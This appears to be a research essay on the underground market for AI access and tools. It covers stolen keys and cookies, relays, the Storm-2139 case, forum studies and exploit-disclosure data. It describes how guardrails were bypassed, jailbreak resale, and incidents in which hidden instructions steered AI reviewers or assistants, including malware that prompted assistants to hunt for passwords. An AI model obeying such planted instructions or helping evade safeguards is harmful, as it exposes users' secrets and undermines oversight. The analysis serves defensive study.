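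Thieves can use an AI model at someone else's expense by stealing an API key, a long string of characters that an AI company uses to identify which customer to charge for a request. Programmers sometimes leave their keys in published code, where thieves can search for them. Thieves can also steal a session cookie, a small file that keeps a browser logged in and may let whoever copies it into the account without a password. They collect cookies through phishing and malware that copies everything a browser has saved. The victim may lose more than the cost of the stolen usage, because an AI account can also contain source code, customer data and other private documents.

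Trellix found a buyer on a Russian-language forum who used a bot to purchase Claude cookies around the clock. The price depended on the subscription and on how much of its usage allowance was left. The buyer paid up to $2 for a basic paid account and up to $35 for one on the most expensive plan, but 50 cents for a basic account with little allowance left. These wholesale prices suggest that stolen logins are plentiful. Trellix considers it almost certain that the cookies are stolen, though the advertisement didn't say so.

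Some resellers pass on the login itself. Others run a relay, a server that attaches one of its keys to a customer's request, forwards the request to the AI company and returns the answer. The operator of one relay that Trellix describes offered access at 65 per cent below the official price and promised not to add filters of their own.

If a relay charges 35 cents for a request that costs $1.00 at the official price, it loses 65 cents on every request for which it pays full price. It can make money by using a stolen key or free credit, or by sending the request to a cheaper model that costs, say, 5 cents and presenting the answer as the expensive model's.

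Customers would have trouble noticing this substitution because they see only text. In their Malla study, Lin and colleagues had to train a classifier on 15,114 sample answers to identify which of six models was behind a service, and its precision was only 87 per cent. A relay could also use the real model for short or obvious test questions and the cheap one for everything else.

The most expensive accounts ReliaQuest found advertised were the kind AI companies reserve for vetted security professionals, with looser guardrails to allow defensive work. One seller offered them at $140, then raised the price in steps to $600, citing high demand. The seller also advertised API keys at 80 per cent off and welcomed customers who planned to run malicious agents. Another forum user claimed to have paid $500 for a vetted account. ReliaQuest couldn't verify that any of these accounts existed. If they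 do, they give buyers a strong model that needs no jailbreak for much security work, which neither an uncensored model nor an ordinary stolen login provides.

Much unauthorised access involves no theft from another customer. Hou, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Real-world LLM Service Freeloading*, studied software that turns the free allowance of a chatbot's website or app into an API that other programs can use. They screened 5,032 projects on GitHub, using an AI coding agent to trace whether an outside request would reach a free service and return its answer, and then checked by hand every project that passed. The 513 projects that remained drew on 64 AI services by 1,588 routes.

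Most routes imitate the messages that the official website or app would send. About 19 per cent can choose among several accounts or rotate through them, which lets users continue when one account's free allowance runs out. DeepSeek, Gemini, Qwen and ChatGPT were among the most common sources, and someone had turned the restaurant chain Chipotle's customer-service chatbot into a coding assistant. Of the 62 services whose terms the researchers could read, 58 prohibit at least one of the practices involved, such as automated access or resale.

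Hou and colleagues report that 93 per cent of the projects dated from 2026, but this overstates the growth in such projects. More than half contained code older than the project itself, so many were copies or continuations of earlier work, and the search would have missed any project that its owner had already deleted. Interest was very uneven, with 75,841 stars for the most popular project and a median of one. The study leaves out paid subscriptions and developers' API keys, so it doesn't measure how common stolen keys are. Most people who run this software probably just want free answers, although a criminal can use the same code to hide behind a pool of throwaway accounts.

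### The Storm-2139 case

In December 2024 Microsoft sued ten unidentified people for selling access to its AI services using keys stolen from its customers. It later called the group Storm-2139. These details are Microsoft's allegations, taken from its lawsuit and announcements.

Microsoft's *Disrupting a global cybercrime network abusing generative AI* (2025) divides the group into creators, who wrote the tools; providers, who adapted and supplied them, often at several levels of service and price; and users. Members collected customers' keys that were exposed in public sources and used them to get into accounts. They then altered what the services would do and resold access with detailed instructions for producing forbidden material. Much of that material was sexual imagery, including fake intimate pictures of celebrities. According to the original complaint, as summarised in Security Boulevard's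 *Microsoft Sues Group for Creating Tools to Bypass Azure AI Security* (2025), three of the ten defendants had built the system and seven had used it.

The system consisted of a relay and a customer program called de3u. When a customer asked for an image, the relay attached a stolen key and passed the request to Azure OpenAI, the Microsoft service that provides OpenAI's models to businesses. Schneier (2025), in *Microsoft Takes Legal Action Against AI “Hacking as a Service” Scheme*, notes that the requests imitated genuine ones and used undocumented parts of Microsoft's interface. The group may also have targeted OpenAI, Anthropic, Amazon and Google, according to evidence mentioned in teiss' *Microsoft sues cybercriminals for breaching Azure OpenAI platform*.

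Microsoft filed the complaint in a federal court in Virginia on 19 December. It relied on US laws against hacking, copyright infringement, trademark abuse and racketeering, and on Virginia law, according to CyberScoop's *Microsoft moves to disrupt hacking-as-a-service scheme that’s bypassing AI safety measures*. The court unsealed the case in mid-January 2025, according to Akin Gump's *Microsoft Files Amended Complaint in Case Against Malicious Use* (2025). By then a court order had allowed Microsoft to seize a website at the centre of the operation. The company also cancelled the stolen access.

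The seizure and the unsealed papers set the members against one another. They speculated about who the unnamed defendants were on channels Microsoft was watching, and somebody posted what appeared to be one member's real name. Others published personal details and photographs of Microsoft's lawyers. Some people, including suspected members, emailed the lawyers to blame somebody else. One sender claimed that a rival's relay had more than 3,500 users, but had an obvious motive to exaggerate.

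On 27 February 2025 Microsoft amended the complaint to name four defendants, known as Fiz (Iran), Drago (United Kingdom), cg-dot (Hong Kong) and Asakuri (Vietnam). Microsoft alleged that Fiz controlled the website and code for de3u as well as stolen keys, and that an unnamed person in Illinois had access to the relay software. Microsoft had identified that person and another in Florida but withheld their names to avoid interfering with possible criminal investigations. It said it was preparing to refer members of the group to US and foreign law enforcement.

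Microsoft called the members' reaction evidence of a powerful deterrent. The messages show that some were frightened and that the group's members no longer trusted one another, but not that fewer people went on to resell access. The bot that Trellix found was buying Claude logins with no limit on quantity more than a year later.

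## How far the tools have spread and how anyone knows

Nobody publishes sales figures for a criminal market, so every estimate of its size relies on something easier to count, such as forum posts, adverts or accounts in a leaked database. An academic team led from the Cambridge Cybercrime Centre found that AI had changed little on the criminal forums it studied, but several security firms reported that the trade had multiplied within a year or less.

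### Ways of measuring a hidden market

The most common method is scraping, in which a program copies posts from forums or Telegram channels and researchers search the copies for words such as "jailbreak". Scraping covers millions of posts with little effort, but only in places the program can access, and a post doesn't show that anybody bought or used anything. *Towards Automated Cyber Threat Intelligence Elicitation in Underground Forums* (2026) describes a bot designed to fill the gaps by asking forum users follow-up questions. The bot is also a legitimate use of an uncensored model, since parts of it have to reason about attacks and therefore run on a version of Google's Gemma 3 with the refusals removed.

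Buying the product is the best way to find out whether it works, as Lin and colleagues did in their Malla study. But a test buyer learns little about how many other customers there are, and the results go out of date quickly.

A leaked customer database is the closest thing to sales figures. *Stolen AI API keys are paying for hackers' autonomous scans* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that a breach of a service called WormGPT in 2026 exposed about 19,000 users' email addresses, payment data and subscription tiers. Some of those users may not have been paying customers. At the Mistral-based service whose source code leaked, about one registered user in 20 had paid, and the same rate would give WormGPT roughly 950 paying customers. Researchers also can't choose which services get breached. Okta's *Inside the underground market for AI access* describes stolen data containing thousands of working login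 tokens for technology and AI companies, but warns that the data doesn't show how popular each service is overall.

AI companies can see what people ask their models, so they know the most about misuse of their own products. But they choose what to publish, and they cannot see what a criminal does with an open-weight model on a rented server. SentinelOne's *LLMs & Ransomware* notes that these companies' reports are the main source on how attackers use language models, and that it is easy to mistake a few cases for a revolution.

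Incident records cover only attacks that somebody noticed, recognised and reported. Group-IB says AI-enabled attacks leave little forensic trace, so the records probably undercount them. The victim of a well-written phishing email usually can't tell whether a model wrote it.

### The Cambridge study

*Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?* (Hughes, Collier and Thomas, 2026) is the largest academic study of AI on criminal forums. It is based on CrimeBB, a Cambridge archive of more than 100 million forum posts and chat messages from over 15 years. The researchers searched the archive for terms such as "GPT", "prompt" and "model" and took every thread with at least one matching post, which produced 808,526 threads by 10 December 2025. They then dropped every thread that began before November 2022, when ChatGPT came out, which left 97,895. The 88 per cent they dropped give some idea of how often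 a word like "model" appears in conversations unrelated to chatbots.

A clustering program grouped threads with similar meanings into 122 topics, 11 of them about AI. These included automated article writing, voice cloning, WormGPT and jailbreaks, and the resale of OpenAI credit. No AI topic exceeded 100 threads in any month, and mentions of WormGPT never reached 25 threads at a time.

The true numbers are probably higher, because the program did not assign a thread to any topic if it resembled too few others. On six boards devoted to AI, it left out 43.7 per cent of the threads. If it left out the same share of the threads on each topic, a topic with 100 threads would have had about 178. A new kind of attack that came up in fewer than ten threads could not have formed a topic.

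Two of the researchers therefore also read about 3,200 threads closely. They picked 300 at random and 300 from across the topics. A language model chose the other 2,600 or so by looking for discussion of "vibe coding" (writing software by describing it to an AI system) and its use in hacking. One researcher went through more than 20,000 further discussions. The threads the model chose were longer and more detailed than the rest, but Hughes and colleagues say those threads alone would have given a "wholly misleading" picture. The random threads contained more common uses of AI that the model had not been told to look for. Any firm that searches for AI crime and reports what it finds risks the same bias.

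Forum members showed plenty of interest in "dark AI", meaning chatbots sold for crime. Many asked for free access, but few said the products had helped them. People who claimed to have developed one much-publicised chatbot admitted it was "nothing more than an unrestricted ChatGPT". Members have discussed dark AI less since early 2024, as they turned to jailbreaking mainstream models.

Jailbreaking also became harder. After late 2024, members complained that jailbreaks were difficult to find and usually worked for only a few days or a week. Some switched to open-weight models, where a jailbreak keeps working because the downloaded model doesn't change, but these models were slower and generally much less useful. Hughes and colleagues conclude that guardrails make misuse difficult enough to stop many beginners from doing it at scale. They openly criticize the AI industry and call this finding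 counter-intuitive for a critical paper, so it is unlikely to reflect a bias in favor of AI companies.

Complex adversarial prompting barely came up. Members shared news stories about attacks on companies' chatbots, but the researchers found no discussion of carrying one out. They also found no serious malware for sale with a language model built into it. People were mostly using AI to make money from search-engine spam, cheap e-books, social media bots and romance scams.

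The researchers later extended the sample to 10 July 2026, bringing it to 175,290 threads, and read 575 of them. From January 2026, large numbers of members began using Claude for ordinary programming, as legitimate developers were also doing. Beginners complained that they still couldn't get much out of it. Jailbreaks became more elaborate, and scams selling nonexistent access to Claude became more common. The researchers still found no evidence that AI had changed the structure of the hacking trade.

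Thread counts can also mislead. The extended sample has 77,395 more threads than the first, but some may be older threads that the archive added in the meantime, and a thread qualifies if one person in it mentions Gemini. If all the extra threads were new, the average would have risen from about 2,600 threads a month to about 11,000, but Hughes and colleagues do not claim that it did.

The study's main weakness is that it covers only forums anyone can join. It leaves out invitation-only groups, private messages and the larger criminal organisations, and the researchers accept that some communities may have moved to Discord or Telegram. The listed search terms are also in English, so a Russian thread would match only if it contained a name like "Claude" or an abbreviation like "GPT".

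Hughes and colleagues reply that criminals normally sell whatever works, so if AI had transformed hacking in closed groups, guides, tools and services based on it should have reached the open forums by now. This argument is persuasive for mass-market fraud but less so for jailbreaks and prompt injections. Selling one widely makes the AI company more likely to notice and block it, so someone with a good one has a reason to keep it secret.

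### What the security firms count

Three firms' figures have been widely covered. RED Security, a Russian company, found about five times as many adverts for AI attack and fraud tools as a year earlier, according to CNews' *На теневых форумах за год в пять раз выросло число предложений ИИ-инструментов* (2026). Pogorelec reports Bitsight's figures, which measure discussion of AI agents and related subjects. Muncaster (2026) reports in *Infosecurity Europe* that Halcyon, which sells protection against ransomware, presented the sharpest rise of the three at a London trade show in June.

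| Firm | What it counted | Period | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| RED Security | Adverts for AI attack and fraud tools | Year to October 2026 | About fivefold |
| Bitsight | Mentions of AI agents, prompt injection and a standard for connecting agents to tools, on 16 forums | February to August 2026 | Up 67% |
| Halcyon | Posts about AI tools, in 102 channels, forums and markets | December 2025 to February 2026 | From 38 to 1,486 |

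*Дипфейки и джейлбрейк* (Третьяк, 2026) reported RED Security's figure as a fivefold rise in demand, but the figure counts adverts, which measure supply. Sellers who can't find customers may well advertise more.

The 700,000 adverts cited with the claim are all those the company analysed, not just those offering AI tools. RED Security says that 25 per cent of adverts were for deepfakes and 22 per cent for jailbreak prompts, but these must be shares of the AI adverts alone. In July the company said that leaked databases made up 47 per cent of darknet adverts, according to CNews' *RED Security SOC* (2026). If all three were shares of the same total, only 6 per cent would be left for drugs, malware, stolen cards and everything else. Without the starting number of AI adverts, readers can't tell whether a fivefold rise means 200 growing to 1,000 or 20,000 growing to 100,000.

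The fivefold rise is hard to reconcile with another announcement the company made three days earlier. According to CNews' *Каждое третье объявление об ИИ на теневых форумах предлагает готовый сервис* (2026), the company said that adverts for complete AI services had tripled in a year and made up 34 per cent of posts about AI attacks and fraud. The company described this as a shift towards ready-made services. But if all AI adverts had grown fivefold and these only threefold, their share would have fallen from about 57 per cent to 34. The company presumably used different definitions in the two announcements.

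Halcyon's rise of more than 3,800 per cent is so large partly because the starting count was low. It found 38 posts in December across 102 sources, or about one for every three sources. Criminals had begun advertising such chatbots three years earlier, so the low count suggests a narrow definition or gaps in the data more than an empty market. Even the February figure is fewer than 15 posts per source, and some of those could be repeats, since Cynthia Kaiser, who presented the findings, said that sellers use Telegram bots to distribute their products automatically. Her team also found that most of the offers were for jailbroken or stolen access to AI services.

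Bitsight was more careful, because it compared AI with other subjects on the same forums. Talk of AI grew 45 per cent, while mentions of ransomware fell 49 per cent and mentions of phishing fell 8.5 per cent. Talk of agents and related subjects rose by only about 15 per cent relative to talk of AI as a whole. That category also combines prompt injection, which is an attack on AI, with agents, which criminals may just be using to write code. Jailbreaks were the most popular AI subject, and mentions of them rose by about three quarters. This doesn't necessarily mean that more jailbreaks worked, since people whose jailbreaks keep failing have more reason to ask for new ones.

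Flashpoint, another threat-intelligence firm, found criminal AI toolkits mentioned in more than 22 million posts in the first half of 2026, according to SiliconANGLE's *Criminals have moved AI out of testing and into daily use* (2026). That is more than a fifth of the number of posts CrimeBB holds on all subjects, spanning more than 15 years. Flashpoint searches far more places, but people are unlikely to have written 22 million separate messages about these toolkits, and automatic reposting may explain much of the total. An earlier Flashpoint report announced a 1,500 per cent increase in illicit discussion of AI, according to TechRadar's *In 2026 cybercrime has reached a point of total convergence* (2026).

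BI.ZONE's *Dark AI* (2026) says that underground platforms had only isolated posts about AI-powered attacks before 2025, and that at least seven forums now have threads devoted to them. This conflicts with the other evidence, because Lin and colleagues found criminal chatbots on sale in 2023, and discussion of dark AI in the Cambridge data was already falling in early 2024. The Russian firm may have been watching forums that took up the subject later.

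All these firms sell security products or intelligence, so they benefit when customers worry. Their counts may be accurate, but they have a reason to publicise the biggest percentage they can find. Some competitors make more modest claims. Recorded Future's *State of Security* (2026) says most of the use the company has observed is at an early stage, and SentinelOne finds that language models speed up attackers' existing work without transforming it.

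### How both pictures can hold

Most of the conflict between the figures disappears when absolute numbers are considered alongside growth rates. A topic that grows from 15 forum threads a month to 75 has grown fivefold but still has fewer than 100 threads a month. The figures also cover different periods. The main Cambridge sample ends in December 2025, while most of the growth the firms reported came in 2026, when the Cambridge researchers also saw forum members take up AI much more widely.

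The products have also changed. Bitsight found that mentions of branded criminal chatbots fell by 8.7 per cent, in line with the Cambridge finding on dark AI. ReliaQuest says the trade has moved on to jailbreak prompts, discounted accounts, lists of uncensored models, and specialists who build things like AI call centres. A count of criminal chatbots alone will show a decline even when a count of everything connected with AI shows rapid growth.

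The number of adverts can also grow with little change in crime, because most sellers are offering a cheaper or more convenient way to do what their customers already did. RED Security's own analyst says that many of the attacks are primitive and fairly easy to detect, and that the danger comes from their number. Skill still seems to matter. Check Point Research's *AI Threat Landscape Digest January-February 2026* (2026) finds that criminals who do well with AI combine it with expertise in their field. Sophos' *AI in the underground* reports that since January 2026, more forum users have been trying to hire or team up with people who can use AI for them.

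Part of the disagreement remains because Flashpoint argues that criminals now produce much of their malicious code and phishing in closed environments that defenders can't observe. If so, both the Cambridge study and the firms' counts of public posts would miss it. The claim is plausible, since anyone can run an open-weight model in private, but unobserved activity can't support a growth figure. The WormGPT breach is better evidence that public discussion is a poor guide to use. The brand had about 19,000 users but came up in fewer than 25 threads at a time in the Cambridge data.

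### Attacks on machine learning outside the laboratory

Most of these figures concern criminals who use AI. Attacks that exploit the weaknesses of machine learning are much harder to find in the record. The best-known statement of the problem is *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (2022), by Apruzzese and colleagues from universities and industry. They argued that real attackers prefer simple tricks, based on knowledge of the target, over the gradient calculations behind many academic evasion attacks. Their evidence included the 100 crudely altered phishing pages that had confused a commercial detector.

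Some researchers have since tested attacks on real systems. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) shows that changing a few bytes of a file can get it past a detector in actual use. It recommends that other researchers find real systems and demonstrate specific harm instead of attacking imaginary ones. Such work narrows the gap between research and real attacks, but the attackers are still researchers.

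Criminals advertise tools as able to evade AI. Darktrace's *Xillen Stealer updates to version 5 to evade AI detection* describes a data-stealing program that comes with encrypted text and a packer. Malware writers used both long before scanners used machine learning, so a tool advertised this way does not necessarily contain any adversarial machine learning.

Model extraction is the clearest exception. Google reports that it has found and stopped frequent attempts by researchers and by companies around the world to copy its models using their answers. It says it has not seen state-backed hacking groups directly attack frontier models or generative AI products. Extraction has an obvious commercial motive, and Google is well placed to spot it because the queries go to its own servers. Google may be less likely to notice an attack on a product another company has built with its model.

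Prompt injection is less well documented in real use than its prominence in research would suggest. The malware and phishing emails found in 2025 with hidden instructions for AI scanners were real attempts to fool them, but none is known to have succeeded. In June 2025 Aim Security revealed that a single email could make Microsoft 365 Copilot leak a company's data. Microsoft fixed the flaw and said that no customers had been affected. The following month, Nikkei found 17 research papers in which academics had hidden instructions to AI reviewers, such as to give only positive comments.

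Other incidents are hard to classify, and a database of AI incidents could reasonably include both of the following cases or leave both out. In August 2025 attackers planted malware in Nx, a popular programming tool, and the malware prompted AI assistants on victims' computers to search for passwords and keys. The attack caused real losses, but the malware was already running on those computers and could have done the search itself. In a campaign called FakeGit, criminals set up about 7,600 fraudulent code repositories, more than 800 of which posed as add-ons for AI agents, according to Pogorelec. The campaign targeted people who build agents, but disguising malware as something useful is an old method.

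RUSI's *Beyond the Hype* argues that criminals make little use of these techniques because most of them innovate only when their existing methods stop making money. As RUSI puts it, "if phishing emails work, send phishing emails". Hughes and colleagues add that most companies may not yet have given AI agents much responsibility, which leaves few targets worth attacking. They expect new criminal markets to appear if that changes. The number of agents with access to email, files and money is growing, so the rarity of past attacks is weak evidence about future ones, particularly for prompt injection.

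The frequency of attacks on machine learning also depends on who counts as an attacker. A student who runs an essay through a humanizer is carrying out an evasion attack, so evasion happens every day. But public records contain few cases in which a criminal computed an attack on a model and caused a documented loss.

### Prices as a measure of guardrails

Hughes and colleagues suggest that tracking market prices over time might also show whether guardrails are getting stronger or weaker. In 2023 a forum member was selling fake nude pictures of real women for $1 each. Nobody would pay for these if a free public model produced them on request, so the price partly reflects the effort of getting round guardrails.

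The idea is attractive because prices are public and sellers have no reason to set them with researchers in mind. But Rapid7 calls criminal AI prices "indicative, not definitive", because takedowns, fraud, rebranding and shifts in demand also affect them. Okta's *Signing in without actually signing in* points out that AI companies are raising their own prices, which makes stolen accounts more valuable even if guardrails stay the same.

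One reseller's price list shows how large these other effects can be. CloseRouter offered GLM, a Chinese open-weight model, at $0.053 per million input tokens (the word fragments in which AI companies measure usage), 95 per cent below the official price of $1.12. Guardrails can't explain this discount, because anyone can download the model and remove its refusals.

Advertised prices are also inconsistent. In December 2026 Коммерсантъ reported that criminals were paying $60 to $700 for ordinary models relabelled as hacking tools. CNews' *Начинающим злоумышленникам продают обычные нейросети под видом хакерского ПО* (2026) put ordinary subscriptions to such services at $20 to $50. Buyers who don't know the model is ordinary are paying for the label, so the price reflects their ignorance as much as the strength of any model's guardrails.

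Competition from uncensored models also makes the price of jailbreaks a poor measure of how strong commercial guardrails are. A criminal won't pay more for a jailbroken commercial model than its advantage over a free uncensored one is worth. If open-weight models improve, the price of jailbreaks will fall even if commercial guardrails haven't weakened. And if a commercial model's guardrails became impossible to bypass, the only jailbreaks on sale would be scams, so there would be no genuine price to record.

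The difference between two prices would be more informative than a single price. Suppose a stolen login to a commercial model sells for $20, and a login to the same model with looser guardrails sells for $120. The $100 gap is roughly what buyers will pay to avoid the normal restrictions. If higher subscription prices add $10 to both, the gap stays the same, but it should shrink if the normal guardrails become easy to bypass. ReliaQuest found advertisements for accounts meant for vetted security professionals, which might allow such a comparison, but the accounts may not exist, in which case their asking prices wouldn't show what buyers will pay. Researchers would have to buy and test both kinds of login, which raises legal and ethical problems when the logins are stolen.

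How long a jailbreak keeps working may be a better measure than its price. Researchers could collect jailbreaks from forums, run each one every day on the model it targets, and record when it stops working. They wouldn't have to pay criminals or trust a seller's description. The results would cover only openly shared jailbreaks, which AI companies probably find and block first.

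## Whether publishing attack code helps attackers or defenders

Publishing a jailbreak or an evasion method gives it to attackers and defenders at the same time. Security researchers have argued for decades about which side gains more. Most would warn a system's maker before telling the public, so they mainly disagree about how long to wait and how much to publish. They disagree most sharply about proof-of-concept exploits, programs that show a flaw can be used in an attack.

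Publishing attack code lets other researchers repeat an experiment and gives testers the real attacks they need to find out whether a defence works. It also puts pressure on makers who might ignore a private report of a flaw. Arora, Krishnan and colleagues (2010), in *An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patch Release Behavior*, found that a company was nearly two and a half times as likely to release a patch at any given moment once a flaw had become public.

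The case against publication is that it lets attackers succeed with less skill and time. Turning a description of a flaw into a working attack can take an expert days or weeks, but almost anyone can run the finished program. Thousands of attackers can also use one person's code, while the owners of vulnerable systems have to repair each system separately.

### Shevlane and Dafoe's framework

In *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, Shevlane and Dafoe (2020) break the dispute into conditions that people can check case by case. They compare what happens if researchers publish with what happens if they do not.

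Publishing an attack method most helps attackers who are skilled enough to use it but not to invent it. Publication adds little if they would have found the method themselves or heard about it from someone else. They must also be able to understand and apply what they read. A fraudster who gets nothing from a page of equations may gain a great deal from a program that runs with one command.

The same two conditions apply to defenders, but they gain only if three more are met: publication brings more people or money to the search for a solution, an effective solution exists, and it reaches everyone who needs it at a bearable cost.

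Ordinary software usually meets these conditions, because its maker can send out a patch over the internet. Shevlane and Dafoe accept that disclosing software flaws often favours defence, but they warn AI researchers against assuming the same about their own work. Part of their concern is misuse that influences people, such as machine-written propaganda, because no software update can stop readers from believing it.

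Somebody can try to repair an AI system that is vulnerable to attack, but the repair may be expensive, incomplete or impossible. Musser and colleagues therefore expected owners to rely less on removing flaws and more on limiting the harm those flaws can do. Owners may also struggle to tell whether a repair has worked, because nobody can test every input a user might try.

The answers vary so much between kinds of attack that a single rule for "AI flaws" makes little sense:

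| Condition | Bug in an ordinary program | Jailbreak of a hosted chatbot | Method for removing an open-weight model's refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Would attackers get it anyway? | Sometimes | Often, by trial and error | Yes, because scripts are already public |
| Can they use it? | Easily, once somebody publishes code | Easily, by pasting text | With some technical skill |
| Does a fix exist? | Usually | For one prompt, but rarely for all its variants | Not for copies people already have |
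| Can the fix reach everyone? | Slowly, one owner at a time | At once | No |

### What a delay achieves

Suppose that 1,000 systems share a flaw, a patch is available, and owners repair half of the remaining systems every 30 days. After t days, the number still exposed is

1,000 × (1/2)<sup>t/30</sup>.

Suppose 1,000 systems are vulnerable on day 0 and the number halves every 30 days, to 500 on day 30, 250 on day 60 and 125 on day 90. Attackers can use attack code against all 1,000 systems if researchers release it on day 0, but against only 125 if researchers wait until day 90.

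Early release might make owners repair their systems sooner, but they would have to work much faster to offset the added exposure. One way to compare the two policies is to add up the days each system stays exposed after the code is out. If owners repair half of the remaining systems every 30 days, release on day 90 gives about 5,400 system-days of exposure, and release on day 0 gives about 43,000. If early release makes owners repair half every 10 days, the day 0 total falls to about 14,400. They would have to repair half about every four days to match the later release. This comparison ignores attackers who already know about the flaw, and the more of them there are, the weaker the case for delay.

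The benefit of waiting comes entirely from the repairs. If no fix exists, all 1,000 systems are as exposed on day 90 as on day 0, so the delay needs another justification. Owners might use the time to add a filter or cut the system off from sensitive data. Attackers might also be unlikely to discover the method themselves, but that is a reason never to publish it rather than to wait three months.

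The lack of a fix can even be a reason to publish an attack early. An artist who learns from Hönig and colleagues that simple image processing defeats Glaze can at least stop relying on it for pictures that are not yet online.

The maker of a chatbot that runs on the maker's own servers can change it for every user on the same day, so delaying publication of attack code by a few weeks may protect users nearly as well as a longer delay.

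### What published exploits do to attacks on ordinary software

The best measurements come from conventional software. Arora, Nandkumar and Telang (2006), in *Does Information Security Attack Frequency Increase with Vulnerability Disclosure?*, recorded attacks on honeypots, decoy computers that nobody has a legitimate reason to contact. Attacks jumped and then gradually declined when a patch revealed a previously secret flaw, but patching a flaw that was already public reduced attacks. A patch can therefore alert attackers even if nobody publishes an exploit, because it shows where the program changed.

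Mitra and Ransbotham (2015), in *Information Disclosure and the Diffusion of Information Security Attacks*, used a security company's records of attempted attacks on its clients to compare flaws that researchers had disclosed in full with flaws disclosed through more limited channels. Full disclosure brought the first attack sooner and spread attacks to more targets, but did not change their total volume. The effect was stronger when many flaws were disclosed at once, perhaps because defenders had less time for each. Researchers chose which flaws to disclose in full, so some of the difference may reflect the kinds of flaw they chose.

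A larger estimate comes from *Before We Knew It* by Bilge and Dumitraş (2012), who searched data from 11 million computers for attacks that began before anyone had disclosed the flaw. They identified 18 flaws exploited this way and found that the volume of attacks grew by as much as 100,000 times after disclosure. But disclosure tends to bring publicity, a patch and exploit code at about the same time, so the study can't isolate the effect of the code.

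All three studies suggest that disclosure affects when attacks happen, but their findings differ on whether it increases the number of attacks. The results probably apply well to the ordinary software around AI models, such as Ollama, which owners have to patch like any other program.

Findings about published software exploits apply much less well to AI models. No public catalogue records how often attackers use a particular jailbreak or adversarial example, so researchers can't repeat the software studies for AI. The limited evidence suggests that published evasion code is of little use to most criminals, who prefer cruder tricks. Ready-made jailbreaks are easier to use, but forum members in the Cambridge study complained that the jailbreaks usually stopped working within days or a week. A published jailbreak probably gives attackers a shorter advantage than a published software exploit,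 at least against a hosted model.

### How soon attacks follow disclosure in 2026

By 13 November 2026, researchers and companies had published more than twice as many new software flaws that year as in all of 2025. The security firm VulnCheck had counted 100,222 by then, according to Cornelißen (2026) in *100.000 CVEs*, while another count put the 2025 total at 48,150. Josh Bressers of VulnCheck attributed the high volume mostly to people using AI to search for flaws. Anthropic's Glasswing programme accounted for only 442 of the flaws, so many other researchers and companies are doing the rest of that searching.

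Attackers had used 1,363 of the 2026 flaws, or about 1.4 per cent, and VulnCheck says this share has been stable. Publishing the other flaws may still prove harmful, because attackers may yet use some of the newer ones and some attacks escape notice. Zero Day Clock, a public scoreboard, does not divide the number of exploited flaws by the number registered, partly because more organisations can now register flaws, which raises the number of records without changing the level of danger.

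The number of exploited flaws is rising in every count, though at different rates. If the exploited share that VulnCheck reports has held steady, the number has roughly doubled. *Vulnerability Counts Doubled. Exploited Flaws Rose 37%, Talos Says* (Hinton, 2026) reports a slower rise, which Cisco's research unit Talos measured using the US cybersecurity agency's list of exploited flaws. Attackers had already used one of the 1,415 flaws covered in Microsoft's October release.

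Measurements of how quickly attackers exploit vulnerabilities differ even more, because each firm uses different start and end points. CrowdStrike counts from the release of exploit code, as reported in *Hackers Exploit Flaws Within 35 Minutes, CrowdStrike Finds* (Cerrudo, 2026). Rapid7 counts from disclosure, according to *71% of vulnerability exploitation starts within a week of disclosure* (Pogorelec, 2026). Google's security firm Mandiant counts from the release of a patch, according to figures compiled in *The find-fix asymmetry* (xm4ch1ne, 2026). CrowdSec's *What 500,000 servers saw* (2026) covers attacks on a network of real servers.

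| Firm | Start of the clock | Exploited flaws covered | Time to first known attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| VulnCheck | Publication of the flaw | Its own catalogue | Median of 120 days in 2025, 80 in the first half of 2026 |
| CrowdSec | Publication of the flaw | 332 flaws, late 2024 to mid-2026 | 36% within a day, 63% within a week |
| Rapid7 | Disclosure of the flaw | Third quarter of 2026 | 71% within a week |
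| CrowdStrike | Release of exploit code | Those with public exploit code | 91% within 48 hours, the fastest in 35 minutes |
| Mandiant | Release of a patch | Its own yearly samples | 63 days in 2018–19, about 7 days *before* the patch in 2025 |

VulnCheck's median of 80 days probably differs from CrowdSec's finding that most attacks came within a week because the two firms see different flaws. CrowdSec's servers detect attacks for which the firm has written a rule, which favours flaws that were prominent from the start. A catalogue assembled from many sources can also include obscure flaws that attackers took up months or years later.

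CrowdStrike's figure is the most relevant to the release of attack code and the easiest to misread. Lagonsin (2026), in *Attackers weaponise public research within minutes*, reports that 91 per cent of all flaws with public exploit code were attacked within two days. Cerrudo makes clear that the figure covers only the flaws that attackers exploited. If researchers published code for 1,000 flaws and attackers exploited 20 of them, 18 within two days, the figure would be 90 per cent, even though the code for the other 980 had led to no known attack.

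Even read correctly, the figure doesn't show that the published code caused the attacks. Researchers are most likely to write exploits for serious flaws in popular products, which are also the flaws attackers want to use. Some of those attacks would have happened without the code, though perhaps not within 48 hours. Mandiant's 2025 figure also describes attacks that began before there was a patch, so no rule on releasing code could have prevented them.

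### What AI-written exploits change

The usual case for holding back exploit code assumes that attackers would need considerable time to write their own. AI shortens that time. In *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era* (2026), Google Threat Intelligence Group counted 141 exploited flaws in the first eight months of the year, compared with 127 in all of 2025, according to Greig (2026), in *Google*. The group linked the rise to attackers' quick use of flaws that were already public rather than to a surge in secret ones. It said attackers might be using language models to compare old and new versions of a program and work out what a patch had fixed.

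Google gives the example of a flaw in BeyondTrust's remote-access software that an AI agent had found on its own. One group of attackers was using it within four days of its disclosure, and five more groups were using it within seven. In the 1,000-system example, 912 systems would still be exposed on day four. Holding back the researchers' code until day 90 would not protect those systems from a group that had already written its own.

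Faster repair would help more. In June 2026 the US cybersecurity agency began requiring federal agencies to fix the most dangerous flaws within three days. If owners of 1,000 vulnerable systems repaired half of those remaining every 30 days, 912 would still be exposed on the fourth day. If they repaired half every three days, about 400 would be.

AI may also make it riskier to keep a flaw secret for long, because two people who run similar models over the same program are likely to find some of the same flaws. Ablon and Bogart (2017), in *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights*, studied more than 200 secret exploits and estimated that outsiders found only 5.7 per cent of the underlying flaws within a year. That estimate predates AI tools that search for flaws, so it is probably too low today.

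All this weakens the case for withholding code, but also the case for publishing it, because a tester who can have an AI model write an exploit has less need of someone else's. So far, AI seems to have helped people looking for flaws more than attackers exploiting them. Poireault (2026) reports in *Just 1% of AI-Discovered Vulnerabilities Exploited in the Wild* that VulnCheck found attackers had used only about 1 per cent of AI-discovered flaws. Many of those flaws were new, so attackers had had little time to use them.

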